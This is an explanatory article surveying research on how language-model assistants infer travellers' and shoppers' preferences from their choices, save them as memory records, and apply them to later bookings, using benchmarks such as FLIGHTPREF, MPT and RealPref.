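For comparison, Qiu and colleagues wrote a program, the Bayesian Assistant. It starts with all 624 travellers equally likely, and after each choice it eliminates every set of weights under which the traveller would have picked a different flight. It then recommends the flight that scores highest under the average of the remaining weights. This is the action-only model with β = ∞, except that there is no uncertainty about which flight the traveller chose. Because the simulated travellers never make mistakes, they treat the program's accuracy as the upper limit for any assistant.

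| Assistant | Accuracy after one round | Accuracy after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 33% | 33% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37% | 40% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 38% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% |

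The number before "B" in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters. The small models did little better than guessing and hardly improved with more evidence. A 2024 workshop paper, *Can Language Models Perform Implicit Bayesian Inference Over User Preference States?*, had already found that the accuracy of the Gemma 2 models stayed constant as choices accumulated. Llama 3 70B improved most, but needed five choices to reach the accuracy the Bayesian Assistant had after one.

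The human figures come from 720 people who played the assistant for 48 of the simulated travellers. They are only roughly comparable, because people recommended flights within the conversation and not on the 100 new lists. People improved over the five rounds, but when they had little evidence they tended to use simple rules, such as always recommending the cheapest flight.

#### Where the untuned models go wrong

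Qiu and colleagues tried several ways to improve Gemma 2 9B's final accuracy. Asking the model to reason step by step raised it from 37% to 39%. Describing the flights as plain numbers gave 36%, and extending the conversation from five rounds to 30 left accuracy at 37%.

Asking the model to rate the traveller's preferences helped more. After the conversation, the simulated traveller asked questions such as "on a scale of 1 to 5, what is my preference for price?", and an ordinary program turned the ratings into preference weights and picked the flight. This raised Gemma's accuracy to 48%, GPT-4.1 Mini's from 42% to 50%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 51% to 57%. These models had therefore extracted more from the traveller's choices than their own recommendations showed. The method didn't help Qwen 2.5 7B, which scored 34%.

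Gemma also had trouble picking the flight itself. In another test, Qiu and colleagues put the Bayesian Assistant's estimate of the traveller's preferences into words and gave it to Gemma. Gemma's recommendations were then right 38% of the time, hardly better than before, although the accuracy of recommendations calculated from its ratings rose to 62%. This test is the closest the study comes to a traveller stating preferences in words, and it suggests that an assistant built on a small model could be told exactly what a traveller likes and still book the wrong flight. Qiu and colleagues caution that presenting the preferences differently might have worked better.

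An assistant that uses a model like this should therefore leave the final scoring to a program, which can easily add up four weighted numbers. The designer loses nothing by not using the language model for this step.

### Why uncertain guesses teach better than correct answers

Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned the smallest model from each of the three open families. They generated ten conversations for each simulated traveller, 6,240 in all, and trained each model to reproduce the assistant's side. Training took about an hour per model on four high-end chips.

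The example conversations come in two versions. In *oracle teaching*, the assistant knows the traveller's weights and always recommends the right flight. In *Bayesian teaching*, it recommends whatever the Bayesian Assistant would have recommended at that point, even when that is the wrong flight. The table gives accuracy after one round and after five.

| Model | Untuned | After oracle teaching | After Bayesian teaching |
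|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37%, 37% | 50%, 61% | 57%, 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36%, 38% | 48%, 62% | 57%, 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37%, 37% | 43%, 53% | 55%, 68% |

Both kinds of teaching helped, and the tuned models kept improving from round to round. Oddly, examples with many wrong recommendations worked better than examples with only correct ones.

Suppose a traveller chooses the cheaper of two otherwise identical flights. They are then offered a cheap late flight and an expensive early one, which differ as much in departure time as in fare on the study's scales. If preference weights are drawn as in the study, about 74% of travellers who made the first choice would choose the cheap flight again, and the other 26% would choose the early one.

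The Bayesian teacher recommends the cheap flight in every one of these conversations, because the evidence so far shows only a liking for low fares. The oracle teacher recommends the expensive flight in 26% of them, although nothing in the conversation indicates that these travellers like to leave early. Training on the oracle's recommendations therefore pairs identical conversations with different answers, while training on the Bayesian teacher's recommendations pairs them with the one answer that follows from the evidence.

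A language model should in principle learn much the same lesson from enough correct answers, since the cheap flight is still the more common answer, but the exceptions make the pattern harder to find. However, Qiu and colleagues saw no significant gain from using more conversations, so the exceptions may not be the full explanation.

They did test two other explanations. One was that wrong answers of any kind help by stopping the model from memorizing its examples. To check this, they replaced 40% of the recommendations in the oracle's conversations with random wrong ones, about the Bayesian Assistant's error rate over the five rounds. After training on these conversations, Gemma's final accuracy was only 45%.

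The other explanation was that Gemma learned a correct prior from the Bayesian Assistant, which assumes that all 624 travellers are equally common, as they were in the experiment. Qiu and colleagues therefore also trained Gemma on two Bayesian teachers with wrong priors. Gemma's final accuracy was 76% with the correct prior, 71% when the teacher had Gemma's own prior, and 66% when it had roughly the opposite prior, so the prior does matter. But all three results were better than the 61% Gemma reached when trained on the oracle.

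The tuned models also learned that some choices are more informative than others, which is the difference between a JetBlue booking at $500 and one at $150. Untuned Gemma did no better when Qiu and colleagues showed it lists on which the traveller's choice revealed a lot. Both tuned versions did better with these lists, and the one with the Bayesian teacher improved more.

Designers can also train a model both to imitate recommendations and to estimate the traveller's preferences. When Qiu and colleagues trained Gemma on the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations and estimates, Gemma's own recommendations reached 78% accuracy, and recommendations calculated from Gemma's preference ratings reached 79%. Training on the estimates alone gave 55% and 79%. A company that plans to have a program pick the flight from the model's estimates could therefore train the model only to estimate preferences.

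### From flights to hotels and shirts

The Bayesian Assistant already handles these flights better than the tuned models do, so fine-tuning is useful only if it also helps the models with other tasks. Qiu and colleagues therefore tested the tuned models on tasks outside their training.

The first test used flights described by two to eight features, with additions such as arrival time, length of layover, cancellation policy and number of bags. More features make the task harder for any assistant, including the Bayesian one. The tuned models stayed well ahead of the untuned ones, and their accuracy relative to the Bayesian Assistant's fell only moderately.

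The hotel task has the same structure as the flight task, with distance from the city centre, price, rating and amenities as the features. The shopping task is less similar because it uses real products with written descriptions, and each simulated customer wants a product with certain attributes, such as a machine-washable shirt in size XL. No convenient list exists of everything a shopper might want, so Qiu and colleagues couldn't build a Bayesian Assistant for this task. Instead, they compared models trained on flights with models trained directly on shopping. The figures are accuracies after five rounds.

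| Task and training | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels, untuned | 37% | 41% | 36% |
| Hotels, oracle teaching on flights | 53% | 56% | 48% |
| Hotels, Bayesian teaching on flights | 66% | 65% | 59% |
| Shopping, untuned | 54% | 59% | 43% |
| Shopping, oracle teaching on flights | 61% | 63% | 66% |
| Shopping, Bayesian teaching on flights | 73% | 70% | 69% |
| Shopping, training on shopping | 84% | 82% | 81% |

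The shopping results are the best argument for fine-tuning. Training only on flights with four numerical features still made the models better at finding out what somebody wants in a shirt. But much of the gain may come from something simpler than Bayesian reasoning, such as being more likely to use the customer's earlier feedback at all. Oracle teaching would also encourage that, and for Qwen it produced almost the same accuracy as Bayesian teaching.

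Training on shopping examples was still 11 or 12 points better than training on flight examples. A company with plenty of shopping records should train on them, and the flight examples are most useful where no such records exist.

### Real people as travellers

Qiu and colleagues also recruited 500 people to play the traveller. Each person rated how much they cared about the four features and then chose a flight from each of five lists. The assistants saw the choices but not the ratings.

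The Bayesian Assistant and the tuned models did considerably worse than they had with simulated travellers, mainly because people's choices didn't always match the preferences they had just stated. But the untuned models did much better than before. Most people wanted cheaper flights, so a model could do well by recommending what travellers usually want. When Qiu and colleagues limited the simulated travellers to preferences that real people had stated, untuned Gemma reached about 60%, though it still learned nothing from additional choices.

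The tuned models improved as they saw more choices, and Bayesian teaching again beat oracle teaching. But the models with Bayesian teaching beat the untuned ones only in some model families, possibly because their training conversations included as many travellers who liked high fares as travellers who liked low ones. Such training could weaken the untuned model's sensible assumption that travellers usually prefer low fares. An assistant depends heavily on that assumption after a single booking, so a designer should probably train on travellers with a realistic mix of tastes.

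With real people, the tuned models were also more accurate than the Bayesian Assistant they had learned to imitate. Qiu and colleagues take this as evidence that language models handle inconsistent choices better. In simulations where the traveller picked a wrong flight between 10% and 60% of the time, tuned Gemma again did better than the Bayesian Assistant.

This comparison is a little unfair to explicit calculation, because with β = ∞ the Bayesian Assistant can't recover from a single careless choice. The result is a good reason not to use β = ∞ with real travellers, but a weaker reason to replace the calculation with a language model.

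### Whether the tuned model has an estimate inside it

A model could learn to make the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations without estimating anybody's preferences. It might, for instance, recommend whichever flight most resembles the earlier choices. Such a shortcut could work on familiar lists and fail on new ones. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues looked for an estimate inside the tuned models in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*. By a model's "beliefs" they mean the probabilities for the traveller's preference weights that a researcher can read from the model's internal numbers. They set four requirements for calling a model a Bayesian decision maker:

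1. Its recommendations match those of the Bayesian Assistant.
2. Its internal numbers encode the probabilities that Bayes' rule prescribes.
3. Its recommendations depend on those encoded probabilities.
4. It gets from the probabilities to a recommendation in the way the explicit calculation does.

Most of the results are for Gemma 2 9B. In the fifth round, the version with Bayesian teaching made the same recommendation as the Bayesian Assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version with oracle teaching. These figures also count matching one of the Bayesian Assistant's mistakes as a success. Changing the order of the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either version, as Bayes' rule requires.

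The model's mistakes also looked more Bayesian after Bayesian teaching than after oracle teaching. When the model trained with Bayesian teaching disagreed with the Bayesian Assistant, it gave an average probability of 52% to the flight the Assistant ranked second and 17% to the one ranked last, compared with 48% and 26% for oracle teaching.

#### Reading the estimate

Tsvilodub and colleagues used *linear probes* to test the second requirement. A probe is a simple formula that estimates a particular quantity, such as the probability that the traveller strongly prefers low fares, from the numbers inside the network. They scored each probe by how far its estimates diverged from the Bayesian Assistant's probabilities, where 0 means a perfect match. Guessing that all five possible weights are equally likely scored between 0.62 and 0.77, depending on the feature.

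The best probe for the estimate after four rounds scored 0.25 on the model with Bayesian teaching and 0.40 on the one with oracle teaching. The probes did no better than the equal guess on the untuned model, so the information must have come from fine-tuning, including, to some extent, oracle teaching.

#### Changing the estimate

A model can contain information without using it, so to test the third requirement, Tsvilodub and colleagues altered the encoded estimate and checked whether the recommendation changed accordingly. For each feature, they averaged the model's internal numbers over the 500 training conversations with the strongest evidence of a particular preference, such as a liking for low fares. They then mixed this average into the model's processing of an unrelated conversation.

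If the model uses its estimate, its recommendation should change whenever the Bayesian Assistant's would, and otherwise stay the same. The score weights both cases equally, so a model that never changed its recommendation would get about 0.5. The version with Bayesian teaching scored 0.77 and the version with oracle teaching scored 0.52. Mixing in random numbers of the same overall size had almost no effect, so the disturbance alone can't explain the changes.

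They also exchanged estimates between the two versions. Giving the model with oracle teaching the estimates from the model with Bayesian teaching raised its score from 0.52 to 0.61. Giving the model with Bayesian teaching the other model's estimates lowered its score from 0.77 to 0.61. Better estimates account for part of the difference, but the model with oracle teaching also made less use of good estimates.

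#### From the estimate to a recommendation

To test the fourth requirement, Tsvilodub and colleagues read the estimate with their probes and let an ordinary program choose the flight, much as in the test where a program picked the flight from a model's ratings. For the model with Bayesian teaching, agreement with the Bayesian Assistant rose only from 0.84 to 0.86, so the model was already using nearly everything the probes could find. For the model with oracle teaching, it rose from 0.69 to 0.78, so that model had information about the traveller that it wasn't using in its recommendations.

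The researchers conclude that Bayesian teaching fully meets the first two requirements and partly meets the other two, but there are three reasons for caution. They chose which parts of the network to alter based on what worked for the model with Bayesian teaching, so the 0.52 may understate how much the other model uses its estimate. A linear probe can also miss information stored in a more complicated form. Finally, they compared only the results of the last step with those of the explicit calculation, and did not find out how the network carries out that step.

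The estimate was also spread widely through the network. Altering it at a single point had no effect, and the changes that worked covered 33 word positions and eight layers. In a further test, Tsvilodub and colleagues restricted which earlier parts of the conversation the model could draw on at each step. Agreement fell from 0.84 to 0.56 when the model could only update round by round, and to 0.68 when it had to gather all the evidence at once. The model therefore doesn't seem to keep the running posterior that the formula for Bayes' rule would suggest. A designer who wants to save a traveller's preferences can't simply copy them from one place in the network.

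### Calculating from what a customer says

All these experiments leave out the wording. For a test of Bayesian inference from conversation, we have to turn from flights to shops. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What*, describe a system called SiPeR that recommends products in simulated stores. (They are a different team from the one behind FLIGHTPREF.)

SiPeR first reduces what the customer says to a short record of the intent and any attribute mentioned. For each product in view, a fine-tuned language model then estimates how likely this record would be if the customer wanted the product, and how likely if they didn't. SiPeR ranks the products by the ratio of the first probability to the second. Suppose a traveller responds to a suggested flight with "Any other options?" If 5% of the travellers who wanted that flight would say this, and 30% of those who didn't, the ratio is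 one to six and the flight drops down the ranking.

The language model here acts as the speaker model, and the program only compares the results. On two collections of shopping conversations, SiPeR's first suggestion was right 38.8% and 39.4% of the time, compared with 31.9% and 34.0% without the Bayesian step. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, got 29.2% and 35.1% when its prompt included similar conversations as examples.

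The comparison with GPT-4o doesn't isolate the effect of the Bayesian calculation, because SiPeR was trained on this kind of conversation and has a component that decides which part of the store to show. A fairer test replaced only the calculation with a direct question to the language model, and this version also did worse than the full system. These results favour an explicit calculation over having the model infer everything from the conversation.

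But SiPeR works out which product the customer wants now, not what they will want next time. The short record may also discard wording that Lin and colleagues found informative in the flight game. "The JetBlue flight" and "JetBlue, as always" could easily produce the same record. A booking assistant would need to give the language model the full remark and query it about possible preference weights as well as possible flights.

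### Newer models

The flight results come from old models, and much stronger ones have appeared since. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 Mini were the strongest proprietary models in the study, and the fine-tuned models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters. Qiu and colleagues ask whether models trained to reason at length before answering would still need Bayesian teaching. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a repeat of their flight test with current models.

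*BayesBench* (Jiang, Efroni and Samanta, 2026) tested how seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters updated their estimates over a conversation in similar tasks. The larger models did better, and their updates occasionally matched the exact posterior. This fits the flight results, where the largest Llama model improved far more than the smallest. These findings suggest that a current model might not stay at 37%.

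Larger models don't solve every problem with preferences, though. *Beyond expert users* (2026) tested leading models with simulated customers who had not yet formed an opinion on some features of a product. The models failed to help the customers form these opinions, even though they had up to five turns and a single suitable action was enough for each feature. Helping someone form a preference is a different skill from updating an estimate, but an assistant needs it when a traveller has never thought about layovers.

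*Agentic-Priors* (2026) tests a method in which a language model supplies the prior and an explicit Bayesian calculation updates it with the user's choices. This method may suit the booking assistant well. Across several datasets, it was never significantly worse than giving the language model the same choices in its prompt. On four of the datasets, the prompted model fell further behind as choices accumulated, by up to 17 percentage points.

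The language model's prior helped most at the start. On three datasets, its accuracy advantage over a prior with no information disappeared after one observed choice, while on three others an advantage of 2 to 4 points remained at the end. Priors learned from other people's actual choices did better than the language model's. A booking company with years of sales records could therefore learn its prior from those records and use a language model's guesses for features they don't cover.

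## Remembering the preference and applying it to other bookings

However the assistant estimates the traveller's preferences, it has to save something when the October conversation ends, or in November it will know no more about this traveller than about any other. It could save the remark itself, "I'd like the JetBlue flight". It could turn the remark into a rule, "Book JetBlue". It could save preference weights, such as +2 for JetBlue, −1 for each stop and −1 for each $100 of fare. Or it could save a general description, "Pays more for a comfortable journey", along with the evidence for it, "Chose JetBlue at $300 over a nonstop Delta flight at $200, October 2026".

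Four later bookings show how much the choice of record matters. The traveller flies to Fort Lauderdale, where JetBlue has several flights a day. They return to Chicago after JetBlue has left the route, and need a hotel there. Then a conference in Boston invites them to speak and offers up to $250 for the flight.

| Saved record | Fort Lauderdale | Chicago without JetBlue | Hotel in Chicago | Boston, paid by the conference |
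|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'd like the JetBlue flight" | JetBlue, but no particular flight | No guidance | No guidance | JetBlue, even over the limit |
| "Book JetBlue" | Any JetBlue flight at any fare | No guidance | No guidance | JetBlue, even over the limit |
| Weights for JetBlue, fare and stops | Ranks every flight | Ranks the other airlines' flights | No guidance, except perhaps on price | Ranks every flight, with a doubtful weight on fare |
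| "Pays more for a comfortable journey", with evidence | The most comfortable flight | The most comfortable flight | The more comfortable hotel | Comfort at the organiser's expense |

The rule "Book JetBlue" is a much stronger statement than the traveller's remark. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts preferences into four types: relative (prefers A to B), negative (dislikes B), exclusive (accepts only A) and positive (likes A without minding the alternatives). In October the traveller preferred one flight to two others, which supports a relative preference at most, but the rule records an exclusive one.

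Weights work better for flights because they can rank any list of them. But the fare weight describes how the traveller feels about spending their own money. On the Boston trip, the weights still rank JetBlue at $300 above a nonstop Delta flight at $220, although the JetBlue fare is $50 over the conference's limit. The hotel has no airline or stops, so only the fare weight could apply, and $100 a night for three nights is not the same as $100 on a two-hour flight. A saved weight of 2 also doesn't show whether it was learned from one booking or fifty, so the assistant should also save how uncertain it is about the weight.

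Only the general description helps to choose a hotel, because it adds something the traveller never expressed. They may have picked JetBlue for its timetable or out of habit. Unless the evidence is attached, anyone who reads the description can't tell whether "comfortable" is a guess from one booking or a conclusion from ten years of travel.

The assistant should store the flights on offer along with the traveller's remark, because the same remark is stronger evidence of a preference when JetBlue was the expensive choice. Storing both also lets the assistant recalculate the weights when its designers improve the speaker model, which it couldn't do from the weights alone.

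### Asking users to write the rules

An older approach avoids inference by having users state their lasting preferences. *Interpreting User Requests in the Context of Natural Language Standing Instructions* (Moghe, Xia and colleagues, 2024) studies assistants that apply such statements to later requests. Our traveller might write, "When I'm paying, choose JetBlue if it costs no more than $100 extra." For the trips it covers, this instruction is better than any of the records above, because the traveller has set the conditions and nobody has to guess the reason.

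But few people will write instructions for every kind of booking in advance. Yoon, Kim and Kim (2026) point out in *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* that when preferences are explicit, the assistant's task becomes finding the one that applies. If the traveller has written only about flights, the assistant will find no instructions for hotels.

### Recall, induction and transfer

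Yoon and colleagues built a test, Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling (MPT), of what assistants can do when there is no instruction to find. A *tool call* is a request that the assistant sends to another program, such as a flight search, with details like the destination and cabin class filled in. Fine-tuning on flights can improve a model's skill at learning what shoppers want, but in this test the assistant has to apply a preference from one service to another.

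In a typical case, the user says "Book a flight for my trip" and the assistant has to work out the cabin class from earlier conversations. There are 4,695 cases, based on 459 histories with an average of 15 conversations each. They come in three kinds:

- Recall (1,375 cases): the missing detail appears repeatedly in the history. The user has flown economy several times.
- Induction (1,944 cases): the detail appears once. The user has flown economy on one trip, and has also made cheap choices elsewhere.
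- Transfer (1,376 cases): the detail never appears. The user has never mentioned a cabin class, but has chosen cheap restaurants, free attractions and compact cars.

The test covers five preferences: low cost, high cost, a favourite celebrity, energy-saving settings at home, and booking for one person. Yoon and colleagues required each preference to affect several services, differ between users and last from one conversation to the next. A preference for JetBlue doesn't qualify, because airlines appear only in flight bookings. If a user repeatedly asks for JetBlue, the assistant has to reuse the name in a recall case, but it can't apply the name to a hotel booking.

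Yoon and colleagues built these histories from three existing collections of conversations, and most of the histories don't correspond to a real person. One collection records who asked for recommendations, so they grouped its conversations by person. In another, they split long instructions for household appliances into separate conversations. The third has no record of who its users were, so they grouped conversations in which the choices expressed the same preference and treated each group as one user. They then added unrelated conversations and, in some histories, choices that went against the preference, but always kept the supporting choices in the majority.

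This guarantees that every preference has a right answer, much as assigning weights did in FLIGHTPREF. It also makes the users more consistent than real users. To check the labels for cost and party size, Yoon and colleagues asked 19 people to classify individual choices, such as a cheap restaurant. Their answers matched the labels 89.7% of the time for cost and 97.4% for party size.

#### Why one booking needs support

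The induction cases raise the same difficulty as the October remark. Most people fly economy, so one economy ticket is weak evidence that someone is thrifty. Suppose half of all travellers are thrifty, and 90% of thrifty travellers fly economy on any given trip, compared with 60% of the others. One economy booking then raises the probability that a traveller is thrifty from 50% to only 60%.

Other behaviour can strengthen the case that a traveller is thrifty, because thrift can explain several choices that are not strong evidence alone. If 70% of thrifty travellers and 30% of the others choose a cheap restaurant, that choice raises the probability of thrift to 78%. If 60% of thrifty travellers and 30% of the others choose a compact rental car, that choice then raises it to 88%.

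The calculation assumes that only thrift connects the choices. If the traveller made all three on one business trip where the employer set a tight budget, that budget explains them just as well, and the restaurant and the car add almost no evidence of thrift. Cheap choices on three separate trips, with different people paying, are much better evidence.

#### What the memories achieved

Yoon and colleagues compared several kinds of memory. One gives the language model the full history. Retrieval gives it the five past utterances most similar to the request. Mem0 saves extracted facts, LangMem keeps a structured profile, and A-MEM keeps linked notes. PREFINE, their method, saves a short description of what the user tends to prefer.

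They scored the completed tool calls by *F1*, which combines the share of filled-in details that are right with the share of required details that the model got right. A perfect score is 100. These are averages over five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, for requests with no other context from the current conversation:

| Memory | Recall | Induction | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 49.2 | 39.2 | 17.5 |
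| Retrieval | 31.4 | 30.4 | 15.2 |
| Mem0 | 40.8 | 37.3 | 15.7 |
| LangMem | 44.6 | 43.0 | 16.5 |
| A-MEM | 64.0 | 55.6 | 13.4 |
| PREFINE | 77.6 | 71.7 | 32.3 |

Retrieval scored lower than the full history in every column, probably because "Book a flight for my trip" doesn't resemble a conversation about a cheap restaurant. A-MEM was good at finding details that had come up before but scored lowest on transfer. PREFINE was the only method to score higher than the full history on transfer, though its score of 32.3 is still far too low for an assistant that books without checking.

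Every method did worse in the transfer cases where the history also contained choices that conflicted with the preference. In these cases, PREFINE scored 17.4 on the missing details, the full history 12.3 and A-MEM 8.6. Real histories will often contain such choices, since people who are usually thrifty sometimes splurge.

### Checking a description before saving it

PREFINE updates its description after every conversation, in three steps:

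1. Generate. A language model drafts a new description from the old one, the latest conversation and the tool calls made in it.
2. Verify. The same model, with different instructions, checks the draft against the entire history so far. It asks whether the evidence supports the draft, and whether the draft is general enough to reuse, definite enough to act on and consistent over time.
3. Refine. If the draft fails, the model rewrites it using the objections and checks it again, up to five times. A draft that passes replaces the old description.

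In one example, a user rents a compact car and the model drafts "prefers compact cars". This draft fails the check because it is based on a single conversation and only restates the choice. The next draft, "prefers budget-friendly options", passes because it also fits the user's earlier choices.

Yoon and colleagues removed parts of the loop and retested three of the models to find out which step mattered. The figures are F1 scores for requests without other context.

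| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Full history, no saved description | 29.7 |
| Generate only | 21.5 |
| Generate, then refine five times without checking | 13.4 |
| Generate, verify and refine up to once | 55.7 |
| Generate, verify and refine up to five times | 57.9 |
| Generate, verify and refine up to ten times | 57.1 |

Almost all of the gain came from checking the draft against the user's history. Asking the model to improve its draft without this check made the results worse, perhaps because each rewrite moved the description further from what the user had done. In a sample of 575 rejected drafts, Yoon and colleagues found that too little evidence or too much detail accounted for 64.4% of the rejections.

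The gain on transfer depends on which model writes the description. The 32.3 average comes from descriptions by GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. When Gemma 4 12B wrote them, the average fell to 19.8, and three of the five models did worse than with the full history. The gains on recall and induction shrank much less.

Some descriptions were also wrong. Yoon and colleagues judged that 380 of the 459 final descriptions captured at least one of the user's preferences and that the other 79 contradicted them. Models averaged 62.9 with a matching description and 52.1 with a contradictory one, both well above the overall average of 35.3 for the full history. The two groups contain different cases, but the small gap between them suggests that getting the preference right explains only part of PREFINE's advantage.

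The descriptions carried over to services that weren't used to write them. Yoon and colleagues added seven such services, including campgrounds, ski passes and parking, and PREFINE scored highest with both models they tested. But for requests without other context, it led LangMem by only 2.7 points with one model and 0.7 with the other.

PREFINE's bias toward general descriptions is a drawback for our traveller. After one booking, the check would probably reject "prefers JetBlue" as too specific, and the assistant would save nothing about the airline. That caution is sensible for a hotel, but for the Fort Lauderdale trip the assistant needs to know that the traveller chose JetBlue once. It should therefore save specific choices alongside any general description.

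### Preferences on topics that never came up

MPT has only five preferences, each expressed through a fixed list of options. In RealPref, the benchmark from *Towards Natural Personalization*, Guo and colleagues test a wider range. They used GPT-4.1 to invent 100 users, each with ten preferences that come up in conversation and three on topics the user never discussed, which the assistant should be able to infer. That makes 1,300 preferences in total.

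One invented user likes street food but not fine dining, stays in quirky guesthouses and experiments with unusual makeup. This user seems to value originality, so they probably prefer independent films to formulaic blockbusters. The model has to make a recommendation without being told about the film preference. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then scores the answer from 1 to 5 for awareness of the preference, agreement with it and general usefulness.

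All seven models that Guo and colleagues tested did worse on inferred preferences than on discussed ones. A one-sentence reminder to recall the user's preferences improved the answers. With the reminder, five models did better on inferred preferences than they had done on discussed ones without it. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini still did worse, but the comparison was harder for them because they had already used the discussed preferences far more often than the other models, which rarely used them. Part of the problem for many models is that they don't use what they have already read unless reminded.

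How the user reveals a preference also affects whether an assistant remembers it. In a smaller test with one model, Guo and colleagues added either retrieved conversation turns or Mem0's saved facts to the full history. When users had stated a preference outright, the awareness scores were 4.45 with retrieval and 4.48 with Mem0. When the preference had emerged over several conversations, as with somebody who tries the gym, gives up and then enjoys a dance class, the scores were 3.70 and 4.29. Mem0 did better here than in MPT, where it scored below the full history, possibly because it supplemented the history in this test but replaced it in MPT. An assistant should probably keep both where possible.

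### Rules that another model can use

A written record of a preference is more practical than an estimate spread through the weights of a fine-tuned network, because another model can read it. Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, tested this with CLIPR, a system that looks through examples of the decisions it will face, asks the user about any preference that would affect them, and saves the answers as a short list of rules. The rules worked in situations unlike the ones used to learn them, and other language models could follow them with little loss of accuracy.

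On three sets of ambiguous requests, CLIPR chose the option the user preferred 83.3%, 47.8% and 67.1% of the time, compared with 50.3%, 28.0% and 30.8% for models with no information about the user. Giving the model examples with the right answers, instead of rules, did almost as well on the first set (82.8%) but clearly worse on the other two (38.1% and 27.4%).

CLIPR can ask the user for more information when its accuracy drops unexpectedly. Like PREFINE, it then checks any revision against the user's history. It adopts new rules only if they do at least as well as the old ones on decisions the user has already judged, so one confusing answer can't replace working rules with worse ones.

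### Applying a preference where it doesn't belong

Even a rule that comes directly from the user can be too broad. In the CLIPR user study, an assistant asked what temperature a user preferred for a drink with a meal, and the user answered "Cold, always". CLIPR saved this as "Always serve drinks cold." The rule left out "with a meal", so an assistant following it would serve iced coffee at breakfast and cold cocoa at bedtime. Similarly, an assistant could turn "always JetBlue", given in answer to a question about Florida, into a rule for every flight.

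Guo and colleagues set two conditions for a fair generalization. The new preference must follow from the same reason as the old one, and the topics must be closely related. If somebody wants bullet points in work emails, an assistant may reasonably use them in that person's meeting notes too, but it shouldn't conclude that the person is impatient and give blunt answers in casual conversation. The conditions are sensible but hard to apply. Guo and colleagues' own generalization from makeup and street food to independent films meets the first, but it is doubtful that the topics are close enough to meet the second.

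The assistant doesn't know the reason behind the October remark. If the traveller wanted legroom, a hotel with large rooms might suit them, but if they wanted frequent-flyer points, a hotel where they can earn the same points might be better. Until it learns the reason, the assistant should use the remark for flights and choose the hotel based on what it knows about travellers in general.

Yoon and colleagues usefully separate details that define *what* the user wants, such as a destination or date, from details about *how* they want it, such as price range or cabin class. Only the second kind can express a lasting preference, so an assistant should never fill in Chicago just because the traveller usually goes there. Party size is hard to classify. MPT treats booking for one as a lasting preference, but a person who always travels alone for work may say "book our holiday flights" and need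 four seats.

MPT also lowers the score when a model fills in a detail that nothing in the history supports, instead of leaving it blank. However, the breakdown of the cases implies that at most 117 of the 4,695 are of this kind. A model could therefore do well on MPT while applying preferences far too freely, so its score doesn't show how it would handle the Boston trip.

It would help if the assistant saved the limits of a preference along with the preference. For the October booking, the record might read: "Chose JetBlue at $300 over a nonstop Delta flight at $200, October 2026. Reason unknown. Payer unknown. Use for flights only." The assistant can then see that the conference trip differs from anything it has evidence about. If the traveller later says that their employer requires JetBlue, the assistant can restrict the record to business trips without deleting it.

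### Preferences that change

A saved preference can also become out of date. The traveller may lose their JetBlue status, have a child or get a better-paid job. The posterior update assumes the weights never change, so in 2030 a remark from 2026 has as much influence as one from the previous week.

A simple correction is to allow for some chance of change. In the Bayes' rule example, two similar remarks raised the probability of a JetBlue enthusiast from 20% to about 97%. Suppose there is a 2% chance each month that something resets the traveller's attitude, after which they are as likely to be an enthusiast as anybody else. If p is the probability this month, next month's is

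0.98 × p + 0.02 × 0.20

With no further bookings, the 97% falls to about 81% after a year and 57% after three. Old evidence still counts, but a few recent choices can outweigh it. The 2% is invented, and the right rate will differ between preferences. A dislike of stops probably lasts longer than a liking for one airline's current fares. The assistant can make this correction only if it has saved the date of each remark.

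Neither of the systems that check their records has been shown to handle a change in preference. Hyk and Saisubramanian assume that preferences stay stable, and they designed CLIPR's revisions to correct misunderstandings. CLIPR's safeguard could even block a necessary change. Suppose a traveller books JetBlue 20 times, loses their status and then books Delta three times. "Book JetBlue" fits 20 of the 23 decisions and "Book Delta" fits only three, so CLIPR would reject the new rule if it checked all 23. A dated rule, "JetBlue until June, Delta since", fits every decision and would pass.

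PREFINE replaces its description as new evidence comes in, so in principle it can follow a change in preferences. But the right answer in MPT depends on which preference has the most support in the whole history, even if the opposing choices are more recent. Yoon and colleagues leave preferences that change over time for future work.

An assistant can also make a preference look stable by treating its own bookings as evidence. Suppose it is 75% sure after the October remark that the traveller is a JetBlue enthusiast, and books a JetBlue flight to Fort Lauderdale without asking. If it saves that booking as though the traveller had made the same remark again, its confidence rises to 97%, although it has learned almost nothing. The traveller's failure to object is weak evidence, since they may not have looked at the alternatives. The record should show who made each choice, and the assistant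 should give its own bookings little or no weight.

### What a saved preference exposes

A record of a traveller's preferences can be used against them. A company that knows a traveller will pay $100 extra for JetBlue could show the JetBlue flight first or leave out a cheaper one. Yoon and colleagues warn that a system meant only to fill in a missing detail might use inferred preferences to steer people's choices.

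They recommend letting users read and correct the record, which is practical when the record is short. PREFINE's descriptions average 26 tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process), while A-MEM adds an average of 1,083 tokens to each request. A traveller can check a sentence or two in a few seconds, and the check would often be worthwhile, since 79 of PREFINE's 459 descriptions contradicted the user's preferences. The assistant can keep the supporting evidence separate from the short description and show it to anyone who wants it. Correcting the description should also change how the assistant treats that evidence, or the same mistake will return at the next update.

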